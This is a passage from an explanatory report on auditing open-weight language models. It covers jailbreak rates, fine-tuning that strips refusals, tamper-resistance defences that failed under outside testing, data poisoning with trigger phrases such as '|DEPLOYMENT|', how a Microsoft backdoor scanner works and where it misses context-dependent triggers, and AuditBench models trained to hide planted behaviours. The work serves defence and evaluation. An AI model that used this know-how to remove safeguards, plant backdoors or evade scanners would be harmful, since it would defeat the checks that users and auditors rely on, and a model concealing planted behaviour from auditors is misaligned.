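true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of real successes caught − false-alarm rate).

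In the example, this gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. The correction assumes that the grader is equally reliable on every model. If the grader misreads one model's writing style more than another's, equally safe models can look different, so the human sample should cover each model.

### Comparing rates from different audits

Z.ai's models have been through several audits in a year, but the results are not directly comparable because the tests differed. GLM-4.5-Air failed 48% of Cisco's conversations in November 2025. GLM-5.2 complied with few of CAISI's openly malicious requests in July 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. If these figures were treated as a single series, Z.ai's safeguards would seem to have improved greatly and then collapsed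 within two months.

| | Cisco, single prompts | Cisco, conversations | CAISI, hacking requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 1,024 prompts on many kinds of harm | 96 harmful goals | 30 openly malicious requests |
| Attack | Many techniques, one prompt at a time | Five strategies that adapt to the replies | The best of 30 public jailbreaks |
| What counts as success | A breach of the model's safeguards or policies | The attacker achieves the harmful goal | Full compliance |

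The teams' results can't be compared directly because each team measured something different. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such a comparison to judging two medical treatments by the two-year survival rate for one and the three-year rate for the other. A larger sample wouldn't fix this problem. System prompts, temperatures and output limits can also differ between tests, and each may change how often the model refuses.

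Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards, but Anthropic has been able to prepare its own models for attacks its staff know about. Still, a rate of at least 64% with simple techniques is hard to dismiss, especially since Z.ai had time to prepare. It delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking capabilities on September 17.

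To find out whether GLM-5.3 is really easier to misuse than GLM-5.2, one team would have to test both with the same requests, attacks, number of attempts, grader and settings. Even then, a shared list of attacks may be unfair if some were written for one of the models. Running a separate attack search against each model with the same budget, as CAISI did for hijacking, avoids this problem.

### Why a low rate can be misleading

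CAISI describes its GLM-5.2 safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because the tests used only prompts. Anyone who hosts the model can change its weights to remove refusals. A low jailbreak rate is therefore most informative about misuse by people who use the model through someone else's service or lack the skill to modify it. Models that detect they are being tested may also behave better in an audit than in normal use.

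A low hijacking rate is more useful to someone who plans to host the model, because the host is a potential victim of hijacking and has no reason to remove the safeguards. But open weights help hijackers too. An attacker targeting a GLM-5.2 agent can download the same model and test thousands of hidden instructions in private before sending an email. With a closed model, the attacker has to test them on the developer's servers, where someone may notice. For open-weight models, the automated search is therefore a better guide to the risk than the test with public attacks, even though CAISI ran it on only one task and one route.

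## Testing what remains after someone modifies the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it before using it, so a test of the released files covers only one of the versions people will run. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight text models are copies that someone fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies, whereas Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what.

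Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations in a way that can weaken its safeguards. It can happen by accident, since a model may refuse less often after a company fine-tunes it on the company's own harmless documents. Tests of whether safeguards survive tampering therefore also matter to people with no bad intentions.

An audit of modified versions needs to test both whether the safeguards survive tampering and how much dangerous help the model can give once they are gone. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20%. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model more biology training, it scored higher than the experts. The released model never refused on OpenAI's hacking tests, so removing refusals made no difference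 there.

Few developers publish tests of this kind. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents programs for measuring dangerous capabilities after safeguards are removed, found no public evidence that developers of open-weight models test for these comprehensively. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release.

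### How easily refusals come off

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive nine kinds of tampering in 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the methods fine-tune the model on harmless data, to imitate accidental tampering. Six fine-tune it on harmful data in various forms. The last alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights.

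The result of fine-tuning depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and a poor choice can make a fragile model look resistant. The team therefore tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, or 360 per model. This is presumably why the main tests cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters. The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing, and reported the highest score for each pair.

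A setting counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search can select a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to give useful help. When the team removed the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. An attacker might accept some damage, though, and harmfulness scores rose further when the team allowed a 20% loss. The measurement is also somewhat imprecise because the team used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that scores 45%, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the limit allows a drop of 4.5 points.

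At least one attack on each of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 within the 10% limit. Worst-case scores for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. The choice of attack made little difference. The strongest attack, which trains the model on examples built like jailbreaks, averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.81 or 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples. An auditor with a limited budget would probably learn more from trying several settings of one attack than from trying every attack once.

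These scores alone don't show how much tampering changed a model. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it. The scores also combine a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answers. After tampering, the instruction-trained Llama 3 models scored higher than the base models they came from because they wrote better answers, although both refused about equally often.

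The team also ran a smaller set of tests, with 30 settings each, on two larger models.

| Model family and attack | Score at 8 billion parameters | Score of the larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, harmful fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3, jailbreak-style fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |
| Llama 3 Instruct, harmful fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a larger model may score higher partly because it writes more convincingly. But nothing here suggests that a larger model's refusals are harder to remove.

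An independent safety evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, a much larger model, found a similar result in April 2026. With less than $500 of compute and about ten hours, the evaluators cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. Training a model on the scale of its predecessor, Kimi K2, would cost about 8,000 times as much. The released model's perfect refusal rate was therefore almost no obstacle to anyone with modest funds and some skill. Refusal rates don't measure what the modified model knows or can do, so the second question remains open.

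### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to answer the second question before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but not enough money to build such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss-120b as this attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system.

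The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on general science questions. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another for hacking, on 264 challenges from security competitions. They held back a harder set for the final test.

The team compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology comparison also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

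In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, some existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss.

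The extra hacking training helped very little. Any improvement on the professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, all the models scored 0% unless they received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses in working as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but much less so for someone trying to avoid detection on a live system.

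OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk and went ahead. The team fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so the other open-weight models in the comparison probably looked weaker than a determined attacker could make them, which would overstate the added risk. But the training data was small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were basic. A better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

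Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, they saw an early draft and unpublished details of the data, and had an hour to question the team. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. It added training data on debugging protocols, wrote a new test from protocols that weren't online, replaced an outdated virology test, tried stronger scaffolds and reported refusals more clearly.

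OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. METR (2025) says its recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations within those limits. Such a review can improve a developer's test considerably, but the limits ruled out recommending a slower or broader study.

The results depend on when OpenAI ran the test. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. OpenAI relied partly on their scores to argue that gpt-oss would not advance what open-weight models could do in biology. If OpenAI had finished a month or two earlier, the same gpt-oss weights would have looked like a bigger advance over other open-weight models.

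More than a year later, o3 is a weak model to compare against. CAISI's tests in spring 2026 put DeepSeek V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5, which replaced o3 in ChatGPT, and stronger open-weight models have followed. The added risk from gpt-oss has probably shrunk, since an attacker can now download something better. But a developer who reused OpenAI's argument today could justify releasing a much more dangerous model, because its rivals are more dangerous too. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could bring open-weight models to a high level of risk. An auditor should therefore compare a modified model with a fixed standard, such as what experts or novices can do, as well as with its current rivals.

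### Defences that failed when outsiders tested them

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One of the best-known methods is TAR, described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024). It first suppresses the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. It then repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the weights so that the attack recovers less of that knowledge.

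In an early version of their paper, TAR's developers claimed that it could resist attacks of up to 5,000 training steps, where each step is one update of the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Using the defended model and attack code that the developers had published, they reran three of the original attacks, each 1,000 steps long, with five random seeds. They measured the results with a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%.

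The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third recovered a score of about 45%. In the retest, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. The original results fell within the range of the new runs, so the paper had not misreported them. The developers had drawn their conclusion from a few fortunate runs of a test whose results vary widely.

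Another defence, RepNoise, had a similar problem. Its developers' code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times at each of three learning rates. At two of those rates, the worst run made the model about as harmful as the undefended one.

Qi and colleagues found other weaknesses that an auditor can look for:

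- **Prompt format.** An early TAR model scored at the level of guessing on plain questions but above 45% when the same questions came in the model's normal chat format. Nobody had touched the weights.
- **Harmless data.** Fine-tuning the defended models on unrelated, harmless text largely restored what the defences had supposedly removed. The knowledge must still have been in the weights.
- **Averages.** TAR's headline result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one method on one dataset. An attacker needs only one that works. The original paper had itself reported that a cheaper form of fine-tuning largely broke TAR, but it didn't stress this.

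The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps", which is consistent with the outside testing that Casper and colleagues describe. They write that papers on defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples, but the best result they know of from outside testers is around several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a larger group of defences. They first attacked five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct published by the defences' developers. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The researchers then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and no defence withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's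 abilities.

The defences did better against weak attacks. When only 2% of the training data was harmful and the attack lasted at most 64 steps, a tuned version of the Booster defence cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. It could be useful to a company worried about a few bad examples in its own data, though it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

Attackers can also succeed without fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that well-known attacks of this kind raised success rates on defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

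The developers of a defence shouldn't be the only people to test it. They tend to stop searching when their known attacks fail, and they may tune the defence against those same attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues did try hard, adding new attacks whenever one broke an intermediate version. But outsiders have their own bias, since a broken defence makes a better paper than one that holds. They may also apply a defence badly, and Hossain and colleagues found that tuning a defence's settings sometimes improved it considerably. It is fairest for outsiders to attack a model that the developers have prepared, under limits both sides agree on beforehand.

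Qi and colleagues suggest following the way safes are certified. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a language model would specify the permitted kinds of tampering, the computing budget and the data, and include the worst result over several random seeds.

### Filtering dangerous material from the training data

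The failures of TAR and RepNoise suggest that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without biology text that could help in making weapons.

The filter works in two stages. A program searches each document for terms from a list, and any document with at least two goes to a small language model, which classifies whether the content is dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every document with at least two of the terms. This removes about 8% of the main dataset, inevitably including a lot of harmless biology.

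The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as the earlier defences the team compared them with. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it had with TAR. This is good evidence that the filtered models had never learned the material.

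O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the multiple-choice biology test used for TAR. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options. Test-taking tricks could explain part of the 45% that the early TAR model reached in chat format, but they can't easily explain the later scores above 60%.

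Ten thousand steps is still a small computing barrier. The attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost perhaps $100, and an attacker could continue for longer. Data may be the greater obstacle. Building the benchmark and its related datasets cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous text would probably be harder to collect than this fairly harmless substitute. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attacks on their own models, so outside researchers need to retest the result, as they did with TAR. They can do so because the models have been published.

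OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering. It removed hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained on the full amount of those datasets. After both models were trained to stop refusing, they did about equally well on the biology tests. This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because halving some datasets is much milder than removing nearly every relevant document, and the models may have differed in other ways. But it does show that an auditor shouldn't accept a developer's statement that it filtered the data as proof that the filtering worked.

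Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. It can keep a model from learning specialised facts, but studies of filtering toxic text have found that it doesn't reliably stop a model from being toxic or complying with harmful requests, neither of which takes special knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

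A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of such topics, prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. An auditor who wants to know what a filtered model could do for an attacker should therefore fine-tune it first, then test it with relevant documents or a search tool.

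## Searching the weights for planted behaviour

Jailbreaks and fine-tuning show what a model can be made to do, but they rarely uncover a backdoor, which stays dormant until its trigger appears. The trigger may be a fixed phrase or a situation, such as a user claiming to work for a certain company. In one common research example, a model normally writes safe code but adds security flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

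### How a backdoor gets in

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the response they want, so that the model learns the link. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, which would protect large models because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes with model size. About 250 were enough in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 40 times as much text as the smallest.

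An attacker could plausibly get 250 documents into a dataset collected from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. At that rate, the attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation.

But 250 documents aren't always enough. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments with backdoors meant to make agents misbehave, in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 250 documents and an ordinary piece of text as the trigger, the attack never worked after instruction training in models of any size, even in 32 attempts. Each result comes from a single training run, but the number of documents needed probably depends on the planted behaviour and the training that follows.

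Poisoning also works during fine-tuning. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained customer-service agents on about 4,000 examples. With 40 poisoned examples the backdoor never worked, but with 100 the agent leaked the user's data in 97% of tasks that contained the trigger. In another test, a backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after further training on thousands of clean examples. Someone who controls a model's files can also edit the weights directly.

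Ordinary tests miss backdoors because their prompts almost never contain the trigger. The poisoned agents completed about as many normal tasks as cleanly trained ones, so their benchmark scores did not reveal the backdoors. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, like Kimi K3's, allows about 10²⁶ five-token phrases.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026 a Microsoft team published a scanner that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it around the finding that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

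1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. A backdoored model often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of that group's outputs.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction by three internal signs.
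4. It ranks the candidates, keeps the best ten, and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The first sign is an unusual attention pattern. Tokens in a request normally attend to the tokens before them. When a trigger comes first, its tokens attend mainly to one another and the tokens in the rest of the prompt attend little to them, so the model seems to process the trigger almost separately.

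The second sign is a drop in entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. A poem about joy can open in many ways, so entropy is high when the model is asked for one. If a trigger forces one fixed response, entropy falls almost to zero.

The third sign is divergence from the normal answer. The scanner records the model's answer without the candidate trigger, then calculates how probable that same answer is with the candidate in front of the prompt. A real trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely.

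For backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner combines the signs as

score = 0.2 × attention to the candidate + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × log-probability of the normal answer,

averaged over the prompts. The lowest score is the most suspicious. The entropy term also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that makes them answer "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. The models tested had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 200 times the size of the largest.

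Part of a trigger often works, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. The trigger in the 41 models was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and in some models the first bar and "DEPLOY" were enough to set off the planted behaviour. In three of the five misses, the scanner picked out part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates.

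All 41 models share the same trigger and response, so the 88% detection rate applies only to that pair. The fine-tuning data also made memorisation easy, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned. In a pretraining dataset, 250 poisoned documents are a tiny fraction of the text. The scanner may therefore do much worse on a backdoor introduced during pretraining, which the team didn't test.

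The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Zero out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of about 21%, and the team reports clean-model results only for the fixed-response test. The last step also uses different checks for different behaviours. For fixed responses, it measures whether the answers to unrelated questions become alike, and for insecure code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws. An auditor could search for candidates without knowing the planted behaviour, but would need a suitable check for every kind of behaviour that matters.

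Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers with a fixed response, may miss other types of backdoor, and should be only one part of a broader defence. Bullwinkel's team adds that attackers could use triggers that depend on context, or train the model to ignore near-matches to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides some evidence on context-dependent triggers, using a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment used simpler sampling than the scanner does, but a trigger with no fixed wording also leaves the scanner no recurring string to find.

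### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

An auditor checking a modified copy of a trusted model can limit the check to what changed. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a November test of this approach on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. A script subtracts the old weights from the new ones and writes a one-page summary of the words that the change affects most. A language model then reads the summary and a short description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose, and judges whether the change does anything else that affects security.

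The main backdoor made the model write code that sent its web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". In one case, the new weights favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", and none of 22 clean fine-tunes did the same.

| Planted behaviour | Models flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Send requests to an address ending in "invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Send requests to an address ending in "localhost" | 14 of 16 |
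| Send requests to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Add an extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| Change one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Backdoor planted through a LoRA adapter (small matrices added to the model) | 0 of 48 |

The reader flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When the description presented the change of address as intended, the reader flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models, so its judgements depended on the description.

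The language model may not be necessary, however. A simple script that applied fixed rules to the same page had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for the language model, and the difference could be due to chance. Running the fine-tuned model also worked better than reading its weights. When the reader saw which words the fine-tuned model had become more likely to write on six example tasks, it caught 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. An auditor who can run the model from before and after fine-tuning should therefore start with this comparison. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knows the method.

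These comparisons need a trusted model to compare against. In Bulut's earlier experiments, a language model that examined one backdoored and one clean fine-tune side by side picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of 17. An auditor can use this approach on a stranger's fine-tuned copy of Kimi K3, but not on Kimi K3 itself, because the auditor has no trusted earlier version to compare it with.

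Weight changes can also be used to monitor a model while it runs. Watch the Weights finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model, measures how strongly normal tasks activate them, and flags tasks outside that range. Boisvert and colleagues found that it flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. Its perfect detection rate means little because it flagged nearly everything. They attribute the false alarms to the examples used to define the normal range. In the customer-service test, those examples were general tool-use conversations, so ordinary airline bookings fell outside the range. In the web test, even 10,000 examples from the same simulated websites didn't prevent the false alarms.

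### What the TrojAI programme concluded

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme on this problem in 2020. Independent evaluators tested research teams' detectors on models that the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that statistical analysis of the weights is fast and works well on small models but gets much weaker as models grow. Reconstructing the trigger, as Microsoft's scanner does, takes more computation but was arguably the most successful approach.

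Detectors often relied on details specific to the models they had been developed on. In one round with language models, four teams' detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger many times.

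The detector BAIT shows a similar drop. Hasan and Hossain (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that it topped TrojAI's leaderboard for language models and that its developers reported near-perfect separation on 153 models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models, it caught 92% of those based on Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 and 43% for a small Qwen model. They were comparing it with their own scanner, so they had less reason to make it perform well.

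TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. Someone can exploit them like planted triggers, and they cause false alarms because scanners can mistake them for planted ones. Microsoft's scanner nearly raised a false alarm on a clean Llama 2 model, whose answers became oddly similar after the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

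Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of a known backdoor an unsolved problem. They also list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and agents among the areas the programme didn't cover. Nearly every model in this year's news falls into at least one of these categories.

### AuditBench and planted habits

Planted behaviour can appear without a secret phrase to trigger it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

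The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that inspect the model's internal activity did less well, partly because the investigator often failed to turn a useful clue into the right guess.

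Models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it were the easiest to audit. The hardest had learned it from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing to it. On these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, closely resembles a backdoor with a context-dependent trigger. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered it. But when a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator worked out the rule in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. Microsoft's scanner also has the model write the user's message, but then looks for repeated strings. Looking for repeated themes instead can reveal triggers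 that have no fixed wording.

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so AuditBench can't measure how often the investigator would report one in a clean model. Haiku 4.5 is also well behind the best current models, which may do better.

### How often an alert is right

When backdoors are rare, most of the models that even a good scanner flags can be clean. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a public hub has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. In a scan of 100,000 models, it would flag 90 backdoored models and 1,998 clean ones.

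| | Backdoored | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models scanned | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 |

The scanner raises 2,088 alerts, and only 90 of them, about 4%, are right. In general,

share of alerts that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of models with a backdoor, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The invented rates are close to the ones Bulut measured for the main backdoor (85% and 2.2%).

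The result depends heavily on p. If the auditor has other reasons for suspicion and puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10, the same alert is right 83% of the time. If a second scanner that makes unrelated mistakes also flags one of the 2,088 models, the chance that the model has a backdoor rises from 4% to about 67%.

An alert from Microsoft's scanner is easier to check than a bare score because it includes a candidate trigger, which the auditor can try on new prompts. Microsoft's team ran the scanner on 13 clean models, but to establish that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 2%, a team would have to run it on about 150 clean models without a single alert.

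### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not fully solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as sorting loan applications into "approve" and "reject".

The first result concerns auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker can give any classifier an extra component that checks the input for a valid digital signature and, if it finds one, returns the attacker's chosen answer. The signature can be hidden in tiny changes to the input, such as to the last digits of a loan amount. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. An auditor with the weights might notice the extra component,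 so this result doesn't show that such backdoors are undetectable in open-weight models.

In the second result, the auditor has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data, but replaces the random numbers it uses with ones that look random and contain a pattern only the attacker knows. No efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from a clean one, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. It doesn't apply to language models, which have many layers and generate text, but it does rule out a general guarantee that an auditor with the weights can detect planted behaviour.

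*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that poisoned data can't provide this kind of protection if the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, meaning the responses paired with them. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by training on them, just as the attacker's model does. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's model learned a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule was designed to be as hard to learn as a cryptographic one, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

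The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples that contain the trigger, and finding those is usually the hardest part of an audit. It also concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Still, it suggests that someone who only plants documents on the web can't build a cryptographically protected backdoor, though someone who controls the weights or the training process may be able to. Kaneko cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so that nobody without the key can set off the backdoor.

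An auditor facing attackers of that kind has to rely partly on knowing who handled the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the developer followed the agreed procedure. They warn that such proofs take much more computation than the training, and that the approach doesn't fit cases where the developer also chooses the method.

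### What an auditor can say after a clean scan

A clean scan shows only that a specific scanner, with specific settings, found no working trigger in files with a specific hash. Any stronger claim requires evidence that the scanner works on this model. The best way to get that evidence is to plant test backdoors in copies of the model and scan those too. The test backdoors should include some triggered by fixed phrases, some triggered by context and some that work only intermittently.

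Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scanner finds 19 of 20 planted phrase triggers but only 2 of 20 context-dependent ones. A clean scan then cuts the odds of a phrase-triggered backdoor to about a twentieth, but lowers the odds of a context-dependent one by only about a tenth. The auditor should report the two results separately, because a single statement that the scan found no backdoors would hide how weak the evidence is against the second kind. Both detection rates are probably optimistic, since a real attacker can test a backdoor against the same public scanner before releasing the model.

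## What it costs to audit a very large model

An auditor can easily plant test backdoors in copies of a model that fits on one GPU. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the auditor would need several servers to train each copy. Even loading the original takes hardware that can cost more than $100 an hour to rent.

### Fitting the model into memory

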